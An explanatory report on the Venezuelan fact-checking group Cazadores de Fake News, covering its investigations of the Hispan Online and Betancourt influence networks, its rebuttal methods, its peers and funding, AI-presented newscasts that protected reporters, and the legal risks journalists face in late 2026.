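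Both names belong to an Argentine political communications firm, also known as QSocialNow, led by Martín Buzzi, a former governor of the province of Chubut. After Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the firm produced a poll that supported the Supreme Tribunal's decision to declare Maduro the winner, despite extensive independent evidence of fraud. This earlier work makes the firm's involvement in 2026 more plausible, but it doesn't show who registered the website.

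The registrant's name does not prove that QSocial was involved. Anyone can open a Gmail account in a company's name, and a rival could have entered QSocial's details to embarrass it. The group acknowledged that it could not determine whether QSocial or a third party had entered them. A careless employee is the likelier explanation, because someone planting false evidence would have had little reason to hide the owner of the other domains. But this is an inference about behaviour, and the provider's payment records would be far better evidence.

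In La Nación's investigation of 23 March, the newspaper's sources identified Buzzi's company as the producer of the videos. The domain records and the sources' accounts could each be wrong, but they are unlikely to implicate the same company by chance. Buzzi denied involvement to La Nación. By 24 March, QSocial had not replied to questions from the group and the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado.

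The evidence is strongest on who made the videos. It points to QSocial, though the company's director denies this. The evidence on who set up and ran the websites is weaker. F. G. Medios bought the advertising, but an agency normally spends a client's money, and nobody has publicly identified the client. Nobody outside the operation knows who commissioned it either. Rodríguez's government benefited from the videos, which is a reason to ask whether it was involved but not evidence that it was. A company with interests in Venezuelan oil might have wanted the same coverage.

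### What 47.5 million views mean

The videos averaged roughly 530,000 views each, a high figure for new channels, because the channels bought their audience through advertisements. The total number of views is larger than Venezuela's population, so if most of the views came from there, many people must have seen the advertisements repeatedly.

As with the House of News advertisement, view counts don't show whether anyone listened or came to think better of Rodríguez. Measuring persuasion would require something like a survey comparing people who had seen the videos with similar people who had not.

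The network largely failed to attract people without advertising. The websites had little traffic, and most of the social media accounts had almost no followers. They may have been useful mainly because a viewer who looked up Colombia Actual would find what seemed to be a working newspaper. The group considered the articles credible enough for readers to mistake them for real journalism, but that assessment is not evidence that many readers did.

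By the time the group published its findings about the websites, most of the YouTube channels and 15 Instagram accounts had disappeared. Google, Meta or the operators themselves may have removed them. The Facebook pages and all 30 websites were still online.

Later coverage has not identified the client. Cazadores de Fake News lists no further investigation of Hispan Online in its index of English-language reports. In April, Pistilli discussed the network alongside a separate Russian operation against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and compared it with Russia's "doppelgänger" campaigns, which use websites that imitate the press. The operation against Milei placed more than 250 articles and commentaries in over 20 digital outlets between June and October 2024. The methods are similar, but that similarity does not connect Hispan Online to Russia.

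### The same procedure in the Betancourt case

In August 2026 the group used much the same procedure to investigate accounts defending the businessman Alejandro Betancourt, whose critics were receiving waves of hostile replies on X. Betancourt leads North American Blue Energy Partners, an oil company that operates Venezuelan fields under new concessions from Rodríguez's administration. The accounts praised him and Rodríguez, and less often attacked the opposition leader María Corina Machado.

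This time the investigation began with the replies. The group identified at least 75 accounts, 62 posing as ordinary people and 13 as Venezuelan news outlets. Almost all of the supposed outlets linked to websites of the same name, which led the group to 13 domains registered with the same hosting provider on 26 and 27 July, about a week before the coordinated posting began. The sites had no editorial team, contact page, legal notice or advertising, and in several cases four or five of them carried the same image, Caracas Chronicles reported.

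In the Hispan Online case everything was suspiciously new, whereas 61 of these 62 personal accounts dated from 2011 to 2015. Many genuine users joined Twitter in those years, so the dates alone are weak evidence. But most of the accounts had between 80 and 120 followers and fewer than 300 posts, and some had no posts from before August 2026. Among real people who joined a decade ago, these counts would vary much more.

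The group thought somebody had probably bought the accounts in bulk, because old accounts look more trustworthy and are less likely to be suspended. In its conclusion, the group treats the purchase as documented, but the evidence supports only the more cautious wording, since nobody has published a receipt, a seller's listing or an admission.

All but one of the supposed outlets had between 5,681 and 18,900 followers, although no outlet had published more than 157 posts. Some of the personal accounts left approving comments under the outlets' posts, which a passing reader could mistake for a real conversation. The outlets also used real journalism selectively. When Bloomberg published an article about Betancourt on 17 August, they reproduced the parts that presented him as an intermediary for Washington but left out the American sanctions on one of his partners and allegations about the supply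 of power-generation equipment.

Five fake news accounts and one influential account from La Fábrica de Desinformación ("the disinformation factory") also published favourable stories. La Fábrica is a network of anonymous Instagram accounts aimed at opposition supporters, which Cazadores de Fake News has followed since 2020. Its participation suggests that somebody hired or persuaded people who already had an audience, which the Hispan Online sites never gained.

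The shared dates, host and images are good evidence that the 13 sites belong to one network, and the exchanges on X connect them to the personal accounts. None of this shows that Betancourt or his company ordered the campaign, and it is not known who commissioned or financed it. Replies on X don't require an advertiser, so investigators have no public payment trail like the one that led to F. G. Medios.

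## What happens after publication, and the group's place in Latin America

Internet providers in Venezuela blocked the website of Cazadores de Fake News in 2024, so many of the people it writes for cannot open its articles without a workaround. Providers also blocked the fact-checkers EsPaja and Observatorio Venezolano de Fake News, according to PEN International's *Informe sobre la situación de libertad de expresión en Venezuela* (2026), which seven free-expression organisations prepared for a United Nations review of the country. In most blocks that year, the provider either did not translate the site's name into a network address or cut the connection when a reader requested a page. A virtual private network can get around both methods, but providers have also blocked some of those services.

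### Reaching readers and platforms

The group also posts its checks on Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and X, and sends a digest through Telegram, which it recommends to readers who don't want to rely on an algorithm. X has been hard to access in Venezuela since August 2024, when the government ordered internet providers to block it. According to the group's *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026), several providers began to lift the block after the June 2026 earthquakes, but PEN International still described it as in force in July.

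Partner outlets bring the group readers it would not reach alone. Caracas Chronicles published the Hispan Online findings for English speakers, and La Hora de Venezuela, a coalition of Venezuelan media, published the group's series on official propaganda, *Pueblo o Libreto* ("people or script"). The series won the collaborative category of a national journalism prize in June 2026. In *Veredicto Premio IPYSve 2026*, the jurors (Fallas, Arauz and colleagues, 2026) praised its forensic analysis of accounts and its value to foreign audiences. The prize is a good sign of the group's standing among journalists, but juries read the entries without repeating the analysis.

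Some partners also report stories with the group. It worked with ProPublica, The Texas Tribune and three Venezuelan outlets on a prize-winning series about Venezuelans whom the United States had deported to a prison in El Salvador. It investigated Hispan Online with the Argentine outlet Chequeado, a useful partner because the evidence led to Argentina.

Cazadores de Fake News explains in its handbook that platforms usually treat isolated attacks as free speech unless they clearly break a rule, such as the ban on publishing personal documents. Coordination and fake accounts are themselves against the rules, so a report to a platform is more likely to succeed if it shows that accounts are acting together than if it only shows that a post is false.

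In September 2020, dozens of accounts belonging to members of the armed forces attacked the journalist Sebastiana Barráez after she criticised an army statement that avoided calling a Colombian armed group guerrillas. Fake accounts only a few days old joined in, and Twitter suspended those after the group Cazadores de Fake News reported them. It is much harder to get an officer's account removed this way when he posts insults under his own name.

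### When and how to answer a rumour

The handbook's rules for rebuttals draw on a rumour-tracking method from Internews, an organisation that supports independent media. The handbook tells organisations to decide first whether to answer a rumour at all, considering the possible harm to the public, the risk of amplifying the rumour, whether it endangers their staff or partners, and whether it could damage their reputation.

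An answer to a rumour should avoid sounding defensive and do more than deny it, because a denial alone leaves readers to choose between one person's word and another's. Ideally, it shows the evidence and explains where the rumour came from, so that readers can see how the mistake arose and recognise it when it comes back in a new form.

A video that spread after the 2026 earthquakes supposedly showed a pregnant Venezuelan woman shielding her child with her body. The Observatorio Venezolano de Fake News flagged it as out of context, and PolitiFact found a copy posted on Instagram in 2025. Because that copy predates the earthquakes, readers can tell the claim is false without having to trust either organisation. Many rumours leave no such trace, especially those that begin in conversation or private messages, and a checker may be able to refute them without ever finding their source.

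### "Denying is not fact-checking"

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. Global Voices' *Follow the story* (2026) listed Cazadores de Fake News among the outlets providing daily updates and fact-checks. The group described the false information that followed the earthquakes as the largest episode it had ever documented. Rumours spread about missing children, collapsed buildings and the whereabouts of humanitarian aid, and some people used vague official announcements about aid to run phishing scams.

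The group thought ordinary users had produced most of this without coordination. For instance, a false tsunami alert spread among residents of the coastal state of La Guaira and sent people fleeing until local fact-checkers and the authorities refuted it. The group cited this as a case in which official accounts had helped.

The group's editorial statement of 4 July criticised another official practice, publishing denials with "fake" labels like those that fact-checkers use. "Miraflores al Momento", a government rapid-response account on X named after the presidential palace, was doing this, as were other official accounts and pro-government Telegram channels. The group objected in particular to denials that accused an international outlet and one of its journalists of belonging to a "fake news" machine, and to clarifications that relied on the testimony of a single rescue worker. The account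 mixed these with casualty figures read out by Delcy Rodríguez and a video of her embracing a survivor. The group took this mix as evidence that the account's purpose was publicity.

The practice began before the earthquakes. In January the account dismissed an Associated Press report about Rodríguez as "new version, same sources, and zero evidence", according to Prensa Latina's *Venezuelan government denies fake news against interim president* (2026). Prensa Latina, a Cuban state agency, quoted no counter-evidence from the government. In February Prensa Latina (2026) reported that a deputy communications minister had declared "another fake news story debunked" after the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia described tight government control of the media.

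In the statement, the group sets four requirements for a fact-check:

- The checker publishes the evidence behind the conclusion.
- The checker compares independent sources with one another.
- Every piece of data has a stated origin.
- The checker corrects its own mistakes.

By this standard, a rescue worker's account can be part of a check but is not enough on its own when the institution under question chose the witness. The statement is a criticism of method, though, and a denial without evidence can still be true. The group did not show which of the government's denials were wrong or count how many lacked evidence. It did point out that each denial adds to fact-checkers' work, because they have to check it too.

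The group proposed that state institutions, fact-checkers, the press and humanitarian organisations validate casualty figures together. This would be better than competing labels, but it depends on the government giving outsiders access to the affected areas and to its records.

### Other Venezuelan fact-checkers

Cazadores de Fake News is one of several projects with different specialities:

- Cotejo, founded in 2016, describes itself as the first Venezuelan fact-checking organisation, according to an external assessment by Salaverría (2021). It belongs to the media NGO Medianálisis and mainly checks individual claims.
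- The Observatorio Venezolano de Fake News, also connected with Medianálisis, monitors false content more broadly. In September 2026 it launched a portal on human rights and disinformation with three other NGOs, as reported in Confirmado's *«Un antídoto a la opacidad»* (2026).
- Efecto Cocuyo is a news outlet with a fact-checking section, Cocuyo Chequea, and a WhatsApp chatbot for readers' questions. Chequeado's *Reporte Regional Elecciones en Estados Unidos* (2025) links to its check of a supposed Communist Party card belonging to Kamala Harris.
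- EsPaja, a project of the anti-corruption group Transparencia Venezuela, concentrates on statements by public figures.
- ProBox studies political conversation on social networks, particularly hashtags and the accounts that push them.

ProBox is the closest to Cazadores de Fake News in its interest in coordinated accounts, while Cotejo and EsPaja are closer to traditional fact-checking. Cazadores de Fake News does both, and it is unusual in tracing networks through advertising archives and domain records to the companies behind them. Medianálisis puts more effort into schools. By September 2026 it had prepared more than 50 teachers to set up fact-checking outlets with their pupils (Rondón Nieto, 2026, *Más de 50 docentes están listos para crear medios escolares de fact-checking*).

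### Networks and money

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute in the United States, gives a badge to fact-checkers that pass an outside assessment. Cazadores de Fake News did not have a badge in September 2023, when Cotejo told its assessor that it was the only Venezuelan signatory (Salaverría, 2023). Cotejo's badge expired in March 2025, according to IFCN's *Cotejo.Info* (2024). Cazadores de Fake News does not claim IFCN membership in its methodology or FAQ.

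It is less clear whether Cazadores de Fake News belongs to LatamChequea, a network led by Chequeado. The network had 48 member organisations in 21 countries, according to *Alfabetización Mediática e Informacional en América Latina* (Grunin and Vázquez, 2025). That study of media education included Cotejo and Medianálisis from Venezuela, but it covered only some of the members. Cazadores de Fake News worked with Chequeado on Hispan Online, but organisations can share an investigation without belonging to the same network.

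The group does not name its funders in either of those documents. IFCN signatories have to be open about their funding, so applying would oblige the group to disclose more. Discretion is understandable in a country where officials treat foreign money as evidence of conspiracy. But it makes the group's independence harder for readers to judge, which matters more because its articles are unsigned.

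The effect of recent cuts on Cazadores de Fake News is hard to measure. In an April 2025 article cited by PEN International, the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy organisation, called Venezuela's new NGO law and the freeze on American funding a mortal blow to civil society. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its paid fact-checking programme in the United States, but this probably did not affect the group directly, since Meta drew its partners from certified fact-checkers.

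By July 2026 the group was describing Venezuelan newsrooms and fact-checkers as working with minimal staff and resources. The cuts may have contributed, but money was short before them. When Salaverría assessed Cotejo in 2023, its main aim for the coming year was financial sustainability. Fact-checkers across the region told Grunin and Vázquez that funding determined whether their programmes could continue.

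### AI presenters that protected reporters

Independent journalists began openly using the technology behind House of News after the presidential election of 28 July 2024, when appearing on camera had itself become a risk. The authorities jailed 14 journalists in the post-election crackdown, and at least 22 other media workers had gone into exile by December, according to PEN International.

In August, Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, launched a newscast called *Operación Retuit* with a coalition of Venezuelan outlets. Its two presenters, El Pana ("the mate") and La Chama ("the girl"), were AI-generated. Reporters in Venezuela gathered the news, and the avatars presented it in place of journalists whom the police might have recognised.

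The programme did three things that House of News did not. It told viewers that its presenters were artificial, named the media organisations responsible so that viewers knew whom to hold to account for mistakes, and took its scripts from reporting that those newsrooms had checked.

Disclosure alone would be a weak test. Maduro's presenter Sira was openly artificial too, and such a label does not show that a script is accurate. The label can also disappear when somebody cuts a clip from a programme and reposts it, making the avatar look no different from a covert one. The named newsroom is the more durable safeguard, because viewers can check its website to see whether it published the report.

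Cazadores de Fake News similarly takes responsibility as an organisation for its unsigned articles. In its methodology, the group also promises to identify any significant contribution by AI to its work.

### Objections to the group's work

Most of the large operations in Cazadores de Fake News' index of English-language reports favoured the government or its allies, which could lead to accusations that the group works for the opposition. The group says its policy is to address disinformation whatever its political origin. It has also spent years exposing La Fábrica de Desinformación, which targets opposition supporters on Instagram.

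That work shows that the group will criticise sources popular with opposition supporters, but it is weaker evidence of balance than it first appears, because accounts aimed at opposition supporters don't necessarily help the opposition. In one campaign, at least five of the network's outlets spread defamatory memes about Norbey Marín, who presents a YouTube programme called *Hasta que Caiga la Tiranía* ("until the tyranny falls"). Exposing those outlets may well have helped the opposition.

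The earthquake statement is better evidence, because in it the group acknowledged that some users were fabricating stories to weaken a government they rejected, and that it had not detected a pro-government campaign during the emergency. If the group has checked more pro-government falsehoods, that could also be because there were more of them, since the state could pay thousands of people to tweet. A fair test would compare the group's checks with a sample of viral falsehoods from both sides.

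Another objection is that exposing a hoax gives it a larger audience. For ordinary rumours, the group avoids this by refusing to debunk obscure hoaxes. In an emergency, however, waiting for a hoax to go viral can be too slow. A false tsunami alert can cause a stampede in one town without spreading across two platforms, so the handbook's question about likely harm is a better guide in such cases. Investigations of networks carry another risk, because they show operators which mistakes gave them away. The handbook describes firms that changed their names after exposure and troll accounts that deleted incriminating posts.

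The complaint that removal comes too late is the hardest to answer. The videos of House of News and Hispan Online had already reached large audiences when their channels began to disappear. A late removal still stops further advertising and forces the operators to pay for a new set of accounts. González argues in the handbook for raising the cost of deception in this way, but concedes that fact-checkers are useless if people don't begin to understand what is happening, which is why the group puts effort into training.

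### The legal risks in late 2026

Venezuela's 2017 Law against Hate allows 10 to 20 years in prison for promoting or inciting hatred but doesn't define hatred precisely. PEN International reported that the Venezuelan organisation Espacio Público documented 44 arbitrary detentions linked to critical speech in 2025, including 14 in which the authorities used or invoked incitement to hatred. Since 2024, NGOs have had to register and declare their funding, and the authorities can fine, suspend or dissolve them. Another 2024 law allows up to 30 years in prison for supporting sanctions against the state.

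Registration in Chile probably protects Cazadores de Fake News itself from dissolution, but it does little to protect members who live in Venezuela. People who run such organisations there are at risk. In January 2025 hooded men seized Carlos Correa, the director of Espacio Público. He was missing for nine days, during which the interior minister accused him of using the organisation to launder money.

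The situation has eased since Maduro's capture. The authorities released about 20 journalists on 14 January 2026 and five more in February, and an amnesty law took effect that month. But Rodríguez declared the amnesty over after two months, and several media workers still faced court proceedings or restrictions in July.

Rodríguez asked for a reform of the Law against Hate in late September. The National Assembly approved it in a first reading on 3 November (La Verdad, *AN aprueba en un primer debate la reforma a la criticada Ley*, 2026). The reform would replace prison with fines and community work (Rondón Nieto, *AN aprueba en primera discusión Proyecto de Reforma de Ley*, 2026) and rename the law the Law for Democratic Coexistence (Padilla, *Aprobada Proyecto Reforma de Ley contra el Odio*, 2026).

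The journalists' union SNTP wants the law repealed rather than reformed. It objects that the bill keeps the vague definitions and concentrates the power to punish in the executive, according to Confirmado's *SNTP exige derogar la Ley contra el Odio y rechaza una reforma* (2026). Removing prison terms would still be a substantial improvement for reporters. But a large fine could close a small organisation as permanently as a closure order, and the executive, which labels reports "fake", would also decide which ones to punish as hateful.

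On 19 November the Assembly held a consultation on the bill, focusing on the media and social networks, according to Confirmado's *Asamblea Nacional debate reforma de la Ley contra el Odio* (2026). The bill had not yet had its second reading, and the 2017 prison terms remain in force until a reform becomes law.
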